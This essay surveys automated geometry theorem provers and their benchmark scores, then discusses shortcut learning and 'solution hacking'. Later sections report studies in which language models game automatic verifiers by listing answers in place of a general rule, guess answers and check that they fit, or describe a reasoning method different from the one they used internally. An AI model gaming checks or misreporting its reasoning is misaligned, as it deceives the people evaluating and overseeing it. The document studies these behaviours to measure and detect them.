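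The two halves take turns until neither finds anything new, usually within a few minutes. If the conclusion isn't on the list by then, the language model adds another point and the engine runs again. The simplest example is the school theorem about a triangle with two equal sides, used above to illustrate Gelernter's program. The engine fails at first, the model adds the midpoint of the third side, and the engine finishes the proof.

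Very few human geometry proofs exist in machine-readable form, so Trinh and colleagues made their own training data. They generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, ran the engine on them, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. Sometimes a proof uses points that the statement of the theorem doesn't need. For example, the engine might use two points D and E to prove that AH is perpendicular to BC, although A, H, B and C can be defined without them. The training example then leaves D and E out of the problem and puts them at the start of the proof, so the model learns to supply missing points. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which had at least one added point. They trained the model on all 100 million and then again on the 9 million.

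During its search, the program keeps up to 512 partly built figures, uses the model to generate 32 suggestions for each, and repeats this up to 16 times. That allows roughly 260,000 attempts at a single problem. Trinh and colleagues used 10,000 processors to run the engine.

### The first scores

The 30 problems in the test set, IMO-AG-30, come from Olympiads since 2000. People translated them into a language that the engine can read. That language could express about three quarters of the candidate problems, but not geometric inequalities, for example.

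To compare the program with people, Trinh and colleagues divided contestants' marks on each problem by seven, so full marks count as one solved problem and a four counts as 0.57. Programs get no partial marks. On this scale, the average gold medallist scores 25.9 out of 30, the average silver medallist 22.9 and the average contestant 15.2.

Trinh and colleagues also tested the parts separately. The deductive database alone solved seven problems. With the linear algebra, it solved 14, close to the average contestant, without adding any points to the diagrams. Adding the language model brought the total to 25, so by their figures the model accounts for 11 of the solutions.

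Two substitutes for AlphaGeometry's trained model were less effective. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, solved none of the problems when it wrote whole proofs, and its suggested points raised the engine's score only from 14 to 15. Hand-written rules for adding points raised it to 18, which was the best score for any program without a trained model but seven below AlphaGeometry's.

### Wu's method again

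Sinha and colleagues doubted that Wu's method could solve only ten of the problems. They solved 15 with it using JGEX, a geometry program that could express only 26 of the problems.

More computing time can't explain the improvement. Trinh and colleagues allowed 48 hours per problem, while Sinha and colleagues solved 14 of their 15 on a laptop within five seconds each. Both groups used versions of JGEX, so my best guess is that they entered the problems differently.

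 That is a difference in human preparation, and it moved the score by half.

Sinha and colleagues ran Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's engine, without the language model, and counted a problem as solved if either succeeded. Together they solved 21 problems. Wu's method and the full AlphaGeometry together solved 27, above the gold medallists' average.

The totals imply that Wu's method and the engine had eight solved problems in common. Wu's method also solved five of the 11 problems for which AlphaGeometry needed its language model, and two that AlphaGeometry had failed on, one from 2008 and one from 2021. AlphaGeometry solved six problems that Wu's method and the engine, combined without a trained model, did not.

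Sinha and colleagues call the methods in that combination classic, which slightly overstates their age. Wu's method dates from 1978 and the deductive database from 2000, but Trinh and colleagues built the engine that combines the database with linear algebra for AlphaGeometry. The combination scored 21 without a trained model, but it used an engine that was not available before 2024.

### Random points

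*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, which Boyan Duan and colleagues released in December 2025, goes further and replaces the language model. Their engine is the same general kind as AlphaGeometry's but about 20 times as fast, and it solves 15 of the 30 problems alone. When the engine fails, the program adds points in up to six rounds and runs it again. It makes up to 4,096 such attempts per problem.

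In the simplest version, the program chooses the points at random. It picks an operation, such as taking a midpoint or a reflection, and applies it to randomly selected points and lines. This version solved 25 problems on an ordinary 64-core machine.

The full version, HAGeo, uses hand-written rules that favor adding points where the diagram has a coincidence, such as three lines crossing at one point or a midpoint lying on a circle. The program can search for these because the engine already has numerical coordinates for the diagram. The point F in the 2013 problem would qualify if the figure included the line AW, since that line and both circles pass through F. HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems.

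Duan and colleagues also checked AlphaGeometry's published proofs and found a mistake in the one for Problem 1 of 2020. One step assumes, without proof, that three points are on a line. That reduces AlphaGeometry's score to 24.

The table combines these results. Its last two rows cover later programs with trained models: AlphaGeometry2 from Google DeepMind, and TongGeometry from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Peking University.

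| Solver | Trained model? | Solved out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method, as first reported | No | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | No | 14 |
| Wu's method, rerun | No | 15 |
| *Average contestant* | | 15.2 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine with hand-written rules for adding points | No | 18 |
| Wu's method with AlphaGeometry's engine | No | 21 |
| *Average silver medallist* | | 22.9 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25, corrected to 24 |
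| Random points with HAGeo's engine | No | 25 |
| *Average gold medallist* | | 25.9 |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method (before the correction) | Yes | 27 |
| HAGeo | No | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Yes | 30 |
| TongGeometry | Yes | 30 |

Random points did much better than the hand-written rules that Trinh and colleagues tried. Those rules were fixed templates, such as one that extends a line when two segments are equal and perpendicular, so they could not produce a point that no template described. The faster engine must also have helped, because it allows more attempts in the same time. The two experiments differ in both how they chose points and how fast the engine ran, so they don't show which mattered more.

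### Harder problems

Duan and colleagues thought IMO-AG-30 was too small and too easy, so they built HAGeo-409, a set of 409 Olympiad-level problems. Users of ShuZhiMi, a Chinese app for Olympiad mathematics, had rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 7. The average rating is 3.47, compared with 2.85 for IMO-AG-30.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry, reduced search | Random, 2,048 attempts | Random, 8,192 attempts | HAGeo, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 8,192 attempts |
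|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 128 | 141 | 149 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 87 | 93 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 18 | 29 | 36 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 218 | 263 | 287 |

The random-point method solved 204 problems and AlphaGeometry solved 177, but all of that lead came from the two easiest levels. On the 136 problems rated 4 or higher, each solved 15. HAGeo solved 35 of those, or 45 with four times as many attempts. Even then, it solved only nine of the 65 problems rated 5 or higher. A program can therefore match a gold medallist's average on IMO-AG-30 and still fail on most very hard problems.

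The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaGeometry because Duan and colleagues reduced its search to fit on the same 64-core machine. They kept 16 partly built figures at a time instead of the original 512, and halved the number of rounds. Trinh and colleagues had found that keeping only eight figures lowered the score on IMO-AG-30 from 25 to 21. If the smaller search lowered AlphaGeometry's score by the same proportion here, the full search would score about 210, roughly level with random points and well below HAGeo. This estimate is crude because the problems and the reductions in search both differ.

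AlphaGeometry also had to use its own slower engine. A cleaner experiment would run its language model and the random strategy on the same engine with the same number of attempts. Without that experiment, we can't conclude that the model's suggestions are no better than chance. But the results show that a fast engine with many random attempts can reach the same score, so the score alone is poor evidence that the model learned where to put points.

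### What training adds

The case for the trained models is better on other tests. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*, the TongGeometry paper by Chi Zhang and colleagues, reports results on 225 problems from a range of olympiads. TongGeometry's engine alone solved 101 of them, and adding its language models raised that to 183, so training added 82 problems. AlphaGeometry solved 102, and its engine alone could solve 74 of those. Zhang and colleagues drew the 225 problems from the same pool they used to guide TongGeometry's search for training problems. This may have favoured their program, though none of the 225 appear in the training data. They also didn't test random points.

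On IMO-AG-30, TongGeometry's engine alone solved 18 of the 30 problems. Adding a language model that suggests constructions raised this to 28. The last two, Problem 6 of 2000 and Problem 6 of 2008, also required a second language model that estimates how many steps remain. However, HAGeo also solved the 2008 problem, and the proof that Duan and colleagues print adds only two points, both feet of perpendiculars.

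*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, by Yuri Chervonyi and colleagues, reports results on a larger set of 50 problems, including every Olympiad geometry problem from 2000 to 2024. AlphaGeometry2 solved 42, against 40.9 for the average gold medallist. Its language models trained on about 300 million theorems, but much else in the system also changed. Its problem language covers 88% of the problems, up from 66%. Its engine is more than 300 times as fast and can now treat two differently named points as possibly the same, a common trick in human proofs.

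AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of the 50 problems. Its engine alone solved 16, so the other 26 solutions needed added points. Chervonyi and colleagues report that the program solves two of these 26 when the language model gives only its most probable suggestion, and nine when it gives 32 varied suggestions. Most of the others need a search that keeps adding points to the figures it has already built. With the first AlphaGeometry's set-up, AlphaGeometry2 solves 38 of the 50, and the full system, in which several searches share the facts they find, adds four more. So the model's first suggestion is rarely enough, but its guesses are good enough for a very fast engine to sort through.

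Chervonyi and colleagues say that their geometry experts see "superhuman creativity" in many of AlphaGeometry2's solutions. One of their examples is Problem 4 of 2024, which people usually attack with trigonometry or complex numbers. AlphaGeometry2 added a single point and found a proof within 30 seconds. Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the year's problems, gave the proof full marks. HAGeo solved the same problem in under 20 seconds with no trained model, so finding a proof quickly didn't require machine learning, whether or not AlphaGeometry2's proof was creative.

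A better example is a problem from the 2009 shortlist, from which the Olympiad chose its problems. The task is to show that a triangle is equilateral if a certain smaller triangle inside it is equilateral. As far as Chervonyi and colleagues know, every earlier solution used calculation or proof by contradiction. AlphaGeometry2 found a proof that uses only angles and ratios, after adding more than a dozen points to the figure that few people would think of. The proof is at least new, and Chervonyi and colleagues had expected the program to fail.

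All the programs in these comparisons still depend on human insight. People chose the engine's rules, many of which are theorems that a geometer had to discover, and people usually translated the problems. HAGeo's preference for coincidences is advice that a coach might give a student. The comparisons measure how much a trained model adds to an engine that already contains a lot of geometry. On IMO-AG-30 it seems to add two problems at most, the difference between HAGeo's 28 and a perfect score. It could add much more on harder problems, but Duan and colleagues compared HAGeo only with the first AlphaGeometry on those.

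### How much 30 problems can show

A difference of one or two problems on IMO-AG-30 means little. If the 30 problems were a random sample of similar ones, a score of 25 would have a standard error of about two, so chance could easily explain the gap between 24 and 25, or between 25 and 27. The sample also isn't random, because it includes only problems that the first AlphaGeometry's language could express. AlphaGeometry2 solved all 30, but it solved only 12 of the other 20 problems in the larger set and couldn't state six of them. It also solved 20 of 30 especially difficult shortlist problems.

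Trinh and colleagues' second test, an older set of 231 problems, is easier still. AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% of them, the engine with hand-written rules solved 92.2%, and Wu's method solved 75%. Nearly 20 of the 231 were in AlphaGeometry's training data, while none of the 30 were.

The comparison with medallists is also loose, because contestants read the problems in ordinary language, work by hand and have other problems to solve in the same session. Their averages still give a rough scale of difficulty, but scoring 26 does not make a program equivalent to a gold medallist, even in geometry.

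### Programs since late 2025

Newer programs give the language model more to do. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes one called InternGeometry. Its language model reasons in words, proposes intermediate facts as well as points, and reads the engine's response before continuing. The program can take up to 200 steps in each of 256 attempts. It solved 44 of the 50 problems in AlphaGeometry2's larger set, one more than SeedGeometry, another program with a trained model.

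When Zhao and colleagues let the model add points but not propose intermediate facts, the score fell to 35. When they also removed the model's reasoning in words, it fell to 23. This is some of the best evidence that a trained model can contribute more than points that happen to help, although they also didn't test random points. They emphasise that InternGeometry needed only 13,000 training examples, compared with AlphaGeometry2's 300 million. But they started from a large language model that could already reason about mathematics, and the 13,000 examples don't include that model's earlier training data.

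Li, Bi and colleagues (2026) built another engine in the style of AlphaGeometry's, described in *Euclid-Omni*. On its own, the engine solved 16 of the problems in IMO-AG-30. It solved 22 with a language model that they trained on 100,000 problems, and 17 with either of two older general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they switched off either the rules or the algebra, the engine solved none.

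Other researchers have moved from special geometry languages to Lean, a general language for mathematics in which a computer checks every step of a proof. This was barely possible in 2024, because Lean's library lacked basic notions such as incircles and many geometry problems were impractical even to state. For that reason, according to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Google DeepMind's general prover AlphaProof left that year's geometry problem to AlphaGeometry2.

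*MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) reported Lean proofs of 44 Olympiad geometry problems. One general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.8, translated the problems, and another, GPT-5.6-Sol, looked for proofs. The 44 include Problem 2 of 2026, for which Chen's solution adds eight points. The system translated and proved this problem without human help.

The system proved 29 of the other 43 problems as translated. It found counterexamples to the remaining 14, mostly because the translation had left out a non-degeneracy condition or the order of points on a line. One problem from 2007 begins with a parallelogram, and the translation allowed all four corners to lie on one line, the same exception that Wu had complained about. After experts repaired the 14 statements, the system proved them all. People are not very reliable at spotting these gaps. In a wider set of 200 translations,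 three experts judged 157 to be faithful, and the system then refuted 22 of those.

MechGeo also returns to the algebraic method. The language model plans a proof, splits it into smaller claims, and passes suitable ones to a computer algebra program. That program tries to write the conclusion as a combination of the hypotheses, as in a Gröbner basis proof, and Lean checks the result. For Problem 1 of 2008, the split replaced a system of 16 quadratic equations in 22 unknowns with several small systems, each in at most ten unknowns. This gets around the memory problem that stopped Wu's method on the laptop, but it relies on the model to find a good split.

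Shen and colleagues measured how much the algebra contributed. With a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the system proved 73 of 231 statements. It proved 29 without the computer algebra program and 19 without the tools for turning geometry into polynomials. The language model mattered a lot too. On 200 of those statements, replacing DeepSeek-V4-Pro with GPT-5.6-Sol raised the number of proofs from 67 to 145, and the system refuted another 45. Shen and colleagues removed the algebra only with the weaker model, so their results don't show how much the stronger one depends on calculation.

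## What makes a correct answer a shortcut

People who doubt a benchmark result often say that the system took a shortcut. They may mean that its method would fail if the test changed slightly, or that the method is sound but doesn't demonstrate the ability the test was meant to measure. The second objection applies to Wu's method, but the first hardly does.

### Rules that break

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real use. A decision rule is whatever a system does to get from a question to an answer.

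Researchers trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the positions no longer matched the shapes, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify the pictures by position. More test pictures with the original arrangement would never have revealed this, since classifying by position and classifying by shape give the same answer on all of them.

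The most famous case is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that answered questions about arithmetic, reading and music by tapping a hoof. In September 1904 a commission of 13 people, including a circus manager and the director of the city's zoo, found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer, as he describes in *Clever Hans*. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, he was right in 98% of 42 tests if the questioner had seen the card, and in 8% of 49 tests if nobody present had. In another series, Pfungst and the horse's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, each whispered a number in Hans's ear and asked for the sum, so that only the horse could know it. Hans got three of 31 right. When they repeated the questions knowing the sums, he got 29 of 31.

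Pfungst then put large blinders on the horse. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, and in 6% of the 35 in which he couldn't. Hans was watching for a slight upward jerk of the questioner's head, which came when the taps reached the right number. Questioners made this movement without noticing, so the commission was correct that nobody was cheating.

An earlier attempt with smaller blinders had given much less clear results. In 39 of its 108 tests, nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, and he got 72% of those 39 right. Von Osten counted such cases as tests in which Hans couldn't see the questioner, which made it look as if he didn't need to see anyone. A badly controlled change of conditions can therefore hide a shortcut.

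Geirhos and colleagues give an example from medicine. A network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals, but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned rather little about pneumonia and had instead learned to recognise the hospitals, for instance from a metal token that appeared on one hospital's scans. This helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

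They advise against crediting a machine with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result well enough. They adapted this from a rule the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animal behaviour in 1903. They also recommend running a baseline that can't have the ability, to see how well it scores. HAGeo's random points are such a baseline for testing the claim that AlphaGeometry's language model had learned where to put points. A strong baseline shows only that a shortcut could have produced a score, whereas Pfungst showed that one actually had.

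### A cue, a memory, a guess and a narrow method

At least four different things get called shortcuts, and they fail in different ways.

A spurious cue is something that happens to accompany the right answer in the test. The jerk of the head and the metal token are both examples. A system that relies on such a cue can answer new questions correctly, as Hans did, until somebody removes the cue.

A memorised answer works only for a question the system has seen before. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define memorisation as reproducing earlier text almost word for word, which usually works only if the question's wording changes little. If a model's training data included the test questions, a reasoning test can end up measuring recall. They also describe a milder case. A model that has seen three school arithmetic problems may have to work out the fourth,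 while a model that has seen 10,000 may solve the next one by something like muscle memory. This second case is not obviously a fault, since people call a student who has done 10,000 practice problems well prepared.

Memorisation is also harder to demonstrate than it looks. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) took 100 Wikipedia passages on famous subjects, wrote 12 questions about each, and then made ten versions of each passage with invented names, dates and numbers, keeping the logic of the questions the same. On the reasoning questions whose answers changed with the details, all nine models did worse on the invented versions, and the largest drop on any type of question was 15.7 points. If the models had been reciting memorised answers, their wrong answers on the invented versions should often have been the real-world ones, but they rarely were. Familiar material seems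 to help models in some way other than by letting them recall the answer, so a lower score on unfamiliar material doesn't prove that they had memorised anything in particular.

An unsupported guess is a correct answer whose solution doesn't rule out the alternatives. Suppose someone marks points on a circle and joins every pair with a straight line. One point leaves the disc in one piece, and two, three, four and five points cut it into at most 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces. The natural guess for six points is 32, but the answer is 31. Someone who assumed that the number always doubles and stopped at five points would have been right every time, but would have had no reason to trust the rule.

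Finally, some methods are sound but work in only one domain. Long multiplication gives the right answer to every multiplication problem, for reasons anyone can check, but it can't solve other kinds of problems.

Wu's method, which uses equations to prove geometry theorems, still works when the problem changes. The same proof holds if someone renames the points, turns the figure upside down or stretches the triangle, because its variables already stand for all of those figures. The method also works on completely different theorems, as long as equations can express them. It can run out of memory or reject a true statement, but it then produces no proof rather than a false one. Hans, by contrast, kept tapping confidently when he had no idea of the answer.

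Geirhos and colleagues say that a fair test under new conditions needs a well-defined intended solution. We learn little, for example, when a network trained on photographs fails on random noise. The new conditions therefore have to stay within what the test is about. If the test is about geometry theorems that equations can express, Wu's method is not a shortcut in their sense, even though it fails on Olympiad problems in number theory. Counting that failure against it would make every specialised skill a shortcut, including the human skill of chasing angles around a diagram. But if someone presents the same score as a measure of mathematical reasoning in general, the method cannot do most of what the claim covers.

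Another of their warnings fits Wu's method better. They say we should be suspicious when a simple procedure can solve a set of problems that, as described, seem to require a complex ability. Their example is a standard collection of photographs for testing object recognition, which networks seem to classify largely by patches of texture. The worry is that a method can answer every question correctly without using the ability the test was meant to measure.

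### Solution hacking

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, tried to measure how often language models do this. In their definition, from August 2026, a solution is a hack if its final answer is right but an essential step uses something that experts would not accept as a way of exercising the ability the problem targets. Typical substitutes are numerical search, guessing, and recalling an answer and then checking that it fits. They call this solution hacking, and they decide whether it has happened by asking three questions:

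- Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem is there to test? Guessing an unimportant intermediate value doesn't count.
- Does it replace the targeted ability, or is it another legitimate way of using it? Being different from the official solution is not enough to make something a hack.
- Does the reasoning establish the answer, or does it only show that the answer fits some of the conditions?

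In one of their chemistry cases, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that the percentage fitted, and stopped. It never calculated the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), which would have ruled both out. In another solution that they accept, the model used the data to derive an equation linking the two unknown masses before it tried iron, then used the same equation to exclude the other candidates. Both solutions test candidates, but only the second gives a reason to believe that no other candidate fits.

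In a similar physics case, the model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero. It got stuck on the forces, correctly recalled that the answer is a parabola, and added two lines of justification afterwards.

To get reliable labels, Ren and colleagues gave 21 experts with doctorates 300 solutions from three models: 101 in mathematics, 100 in physics and 99 in chemistry. Each solution went to one expert, who labelled it and later reviewed the label. The experts judged 35.2% of the solutions to be hacks. This figure doesn't estimate how common hacking is, because the sample deliberately included many solutions that an earlier automatic check had flagged.

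Ren and colleagues then used 180 of the labels to develop an automatic judge and kept the other 120 to test it. The judge is a majority vote of three language models, which are given the problem and the written solution but not the correct answer. No model votes on its own solutions. The judge flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to contest problems, and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects.

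Those three numbers are shares of all solutions, including wrong ones, although only a solution with a right answer can count as a hack. So 37.4% is not the share of points on the hardest test that came from hacking. The two harder levels also include some weak models. With only the strongest current model from each family, the rate still rises steeply, from 2.2% to 16.1% to 26.3%. Difficulty may not be the only cause. The rate was only 16% on a very hard physics test whose answers are formulas, but 42% on the mathematics in Humanity's Last Exam, where one can more often guess the answer and check it.

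Removing the right answers that the judge flagged puts Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the contest problems and Humanity's Last Exam together, GPT-5.5 gave the right final answer 48.1% of the time and Kimi-K3 did so 46.9% of the time. The judge flagged 21.0% of GPT-5.5's right answers, which takes 10.1 percentage points off its score and leaves 38.0%. It flagged only 11.0% of Kimi-K3's right answers, which leaves 41.7%.

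### How far to trust the judge

The judge agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the solutions, but it would have agreed on about 65% just by calling every solution clean. It caught 63 of the 103 solutions that the experts called hacks, a recall of 61%, and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 that they called clean.

Ren and colleagues conclude that all their rates are lower bounds. This is narrowly true on the labelled sample, where the judge flagged 32.4% and the experts 35.2%, but it doesn't follow for models that hack less. If 100 of 1,000 solutions were hacks and the judge made errors at the same rates, it would catch about 61 hacks and wrongly flag about 152 clean solutions. The reported rate would then be more than twice the true rate.

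The judge is probably more accurate than that in practice. The labelled sample was full of suspicious-looking solutions, which makes false alarms more likely, and the judge flagged only 2.2% of solutions to the textbook problems. Ren and colleagues also used an earlier version of the judge to make a separate estimate that corrects for how they chose the sample. For the three strongest models, this raised the rate from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from about 13% to 22% in physics, and from about 21% to 38% in chemistry. The original rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, but calling them a "lower bound" is too strong, and a difference of a few points between two models doesn't mean much.

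A further experiment gives some evidence that the flags identify problems the models couldn't solve properly. Ren and colleagues told three models to name the intended technique before starting, avoid shortcuts, and give up if they couldn't find a proper derivation. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems. If the models had been taking shortcuts on problems they could solve properly, the share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts should have risen. Instead, it fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%. On contest mathematics, however, a different version of the instruction raised that share from 51.9% to 56.2%, so at least some of the shortcuts there came from models that could have solved the problems properly.

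A judge of this type can see only what the model wrote down. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes how researchers traced an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it did sums like 36 + 59. Internally, it combined some calculation with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. A judge reading that description would have found nothing wrong with it.

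One way around this is to ignore the model's explanation and, as Pfungst did, check whether the answer is still right when the hint is removed. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a sentence before maths problems that attributed the correct answer to "a Stanford professor". They count a solution as a shortcut if the model is right with the hint and wrong without it. They tested two small models. GPT-4o could not reliably identify the shortcuts from the written reasoning alone.

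### Changing the names and keeping the logic

A tester can remove a hint only if they know what it is. A more general approach is to change everything that shouldn't affect the answer and see whether it stays the same.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used puzzles about trains in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains, some going east and others going west. The model has to write a general rule that tells the two groups apart, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A model can instead list the answers, such as "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east", and so on. An ordinary checker accepts the list because it gives every train the right direction.

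Their second check runs the same output on a copy of the puzzle where the trains and cars have new names but the same colours, lengths and loads. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because there is no longer a train 0. An output that passes the first check and fails the second is a shortcut. The model answers only once, so ordinary variation between attempts cannot explain the difference.

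Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, produced 368 shortcuts, GPT-5 produced four, and GPT-4o produced none. On the hardest 250 puzzles, GPT-5 nano found a real rule for 3% and produced a shortcut for 184 (about 74%). The ordinary checker alone would have given it about 77% on those puzzles and GPT-5 about 50%, ranking the two models in the wrong order.

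GPT-5 mini produced more shortcuts when it had more computing time. It produced none at its lowest setting for reasoning effort, 32 at the middle one and more than 80 at the highest. Some outputs also made the list look like a proper rule. In one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has this particular car, or that one, or that one.

Helff and colleagues attribute shortcuts to training that rewards a model whenever an automatic checker accepts its output. Their comparison between models supports this only weakly, because two of the three Olmo models trained this way produced no shortcuts, and they had to assume how the OpenAI models were trained. Their direct experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of one small model identically, except that the ordinary checker determined one copy's rewards and the stricter checker with new names determined the other's. After about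 500 steps, the first copy scored roughly 3.5 points higher, on a ten-point scale, under the ordinary checker than under the stricter one. For the second copy, the gap stayed near zero.

Tests that reword a problem and ask it again are harder to interpret. *RePro* (2026) compares scores on maths problems before and after a rewrite, keeping only rewrites that passed a check of their validity and answers. Many models did worse, and one small model lost 21.1 points on the easiest level. But some models did better, often because the new wording was clearer or made a diagram less necessary. So rewording a problem can change its difficulty, even if the mathematics is the same. Swapping names after the model has answered avoids this problem.

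Wu's method would pass any test of this kind that leaves the equations unchanged. Such tests are good at detecting reliance on cues or memorised answers, but they cannot show whether a working method is the one the tester had in mind.

### Who decides what a problem targets

To call a correct answer a shortcut, someone has to say which ability the problem targets, and this is the weakest part of the idea of solution hacking. An example from Ren and colleagues shows why. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks the model to find the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, looked for primes nearby, and multiplied runs of six until one matched. Ren and colleagues call this a hack on all three of their questions, partly because the model checked only that the product was correct.

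But in this case checking the product is enough. A smaller version of the problem is to find three consecutive primes whose product is 1,001. The cube root is just over 10, the primes around there are 7, 11 and 13, and 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001. Every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, so no other three primes can work. The same reasoning applies to six primes with a 32-digit product, as long as the primality tests are correct. The search can be a hack only if the problem was meant to test some other piece of number theory, and it isn't clear what that would be. Most people who know some number theory would also start with the sixth root.

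A technique that counts as a shortcut on one test can be the ability that another test measures. *SenseMath* (2026) tests whether models spot quick tricks in arithmetic problems, such as working out 4,999 × 8 as 40,000 − 8. A model that lacks this ability calculates step by step instead. When models reasoned in their usual way, they used the trick in only 20% to 39% of their answers to problems that suited it, compared with 68% to 86% when the instructions encouraged it.

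Coordinate proofs in geometry are a harder case, because nobody doubts that they are proofs. Giugiuc's solution to the 2013 problem compares two slopes and never mentions the point F. If the problem was meant to test finding F, the calculation replaces that step. Experts would still accept the solution as legitimate, because olympiad markers give full marks to any complete and correct argument. It also establishes the answer, and does so for more figures than the problem asked about. By Ren and colleagues' definition, then, it isn't a hack, and neither is a proof by Wu's method if experts treat it the same way.

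That verdict depends on a custom of the Olympiad, though, and the custom could easily be different. If a teacher set this problem at the end of a chapter on Miquel's theorem, a student who compared slopes would miss the point of the exercise. If the problem came at the end of a chapter on coordinates, the student who found F would miss the point instead, even though the theorem and the two proofs would be the same.

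The Olympiad's target also depends on who is solving the problem and under what limits. For contestants working by hand with limited time, finding the right extra point to add to the diagram is often a better plan than a long calculation. A program that can handle polynomials with thousands of terms does not face the same choice, even on the same problem.

The idea is still useful when we don't have to guess what a problem was meant to test. The stated task in the train puzzles is to find a general rule, so a list of trains fails it. The third question in Ren and colleagues, whether the reasoning establishes the answer, doesn't depend on anyone's intentions either, so the thallium solution has a gap whatever its examiner wanted to test.

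Most of what Ren and colleagues found is probably of this second kind. Guessed formulas and guessed answers make up 69% of the flagged solutions in mathematics. Numerical search and enumeration, where disputes like the one about the primes tend to arise, make up about 16%. These shares are rough, because an earlier version of the judge chose the same category as the expert less than half the time. Only one expert labeled each solution, so we can't tell from the data how often a second would have disagreed. To measure how often experts agree about targets, one could ask two of them to name the step a problem is meant to test before either has seen a solution.

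## Whether the method behind a correct answer matters

Judging a system only by whether its answers are right, and not by how it reached them, avoids disputes about what a problem targets. Philosophers have argued about this policy since 1950. Their usual example is conversation, but most of the arguments also apply to geometry.

### Turing's game

The classic source for the policy is Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and proposed a game to replace it. A questioner exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, then tries to tell which is which. Turing asked instead how often a machine could make the questioner guess wrong. The machine's inner workings don't count toward the result.

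Turing defended judging a machine by its behavior partly by pointing out that we never observe other people's thoughts either. We judge people by what they say and do, and he saw no reason to hold machines to a stricter standard. He admitted that a machine might lose the imitation game because it thought very differently from a person, but he didn't see this as an objection to crediting a machine that won.

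Method matters more in Turing's imitation game than it seems to. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the questioner asks for 34,957 + 70,764 and after about 30 seconds gets the answer 105,621, though the correct sum is 105,721. Turing explains later in the paper that perfect arithmetic would give a machine away, so a well-designed one would make mistakes on purpose. A program that proved hard geometry theorems in five seconds would have to hide that too. Benchmarks don't penalize a program for performing unlike a human, so they are a purer case of judging by performance than Turing's game.

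Turing also didn't treat all correct answers as equal. He imagined an oral examination in which a machine has written a sonnet and the examiner asks why it compared someone to a summer's day and not a spring day. He wrote that such examinations show whether somebody understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He proposed testing a suspicious performance by asking more questions, without inspecting the machine's workings. An examiner could do the same with the 2013 problem about X, Y and H by asking what angle the line XY makes with AW. A program running Wu's method could confirm that it is a right angle if someone entered that as a new conclusion, but it would never produce that conclusion on its own.

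### Block's look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against judging intelligence by behavior alone. He imagined a team of people who write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour. The number is finite because a person can type only so many characters in that time. A machine stores all of these conversations. When a questioner types a first line, the machine picks a stored conversation that begins with that line and types its second line. When the questioner replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines and types the fourth. It does nothing else, but its replies are always sensible because people chose them in advance.

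Block's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. If only performance counts, anything able to reply sensibly to whatever a questioner types is intelligent, at least in conversation.
2. The look-up machine is able to do that.
3. The look-up machine is not intelligent.
4. So performance is not all that counts. Whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its replies.

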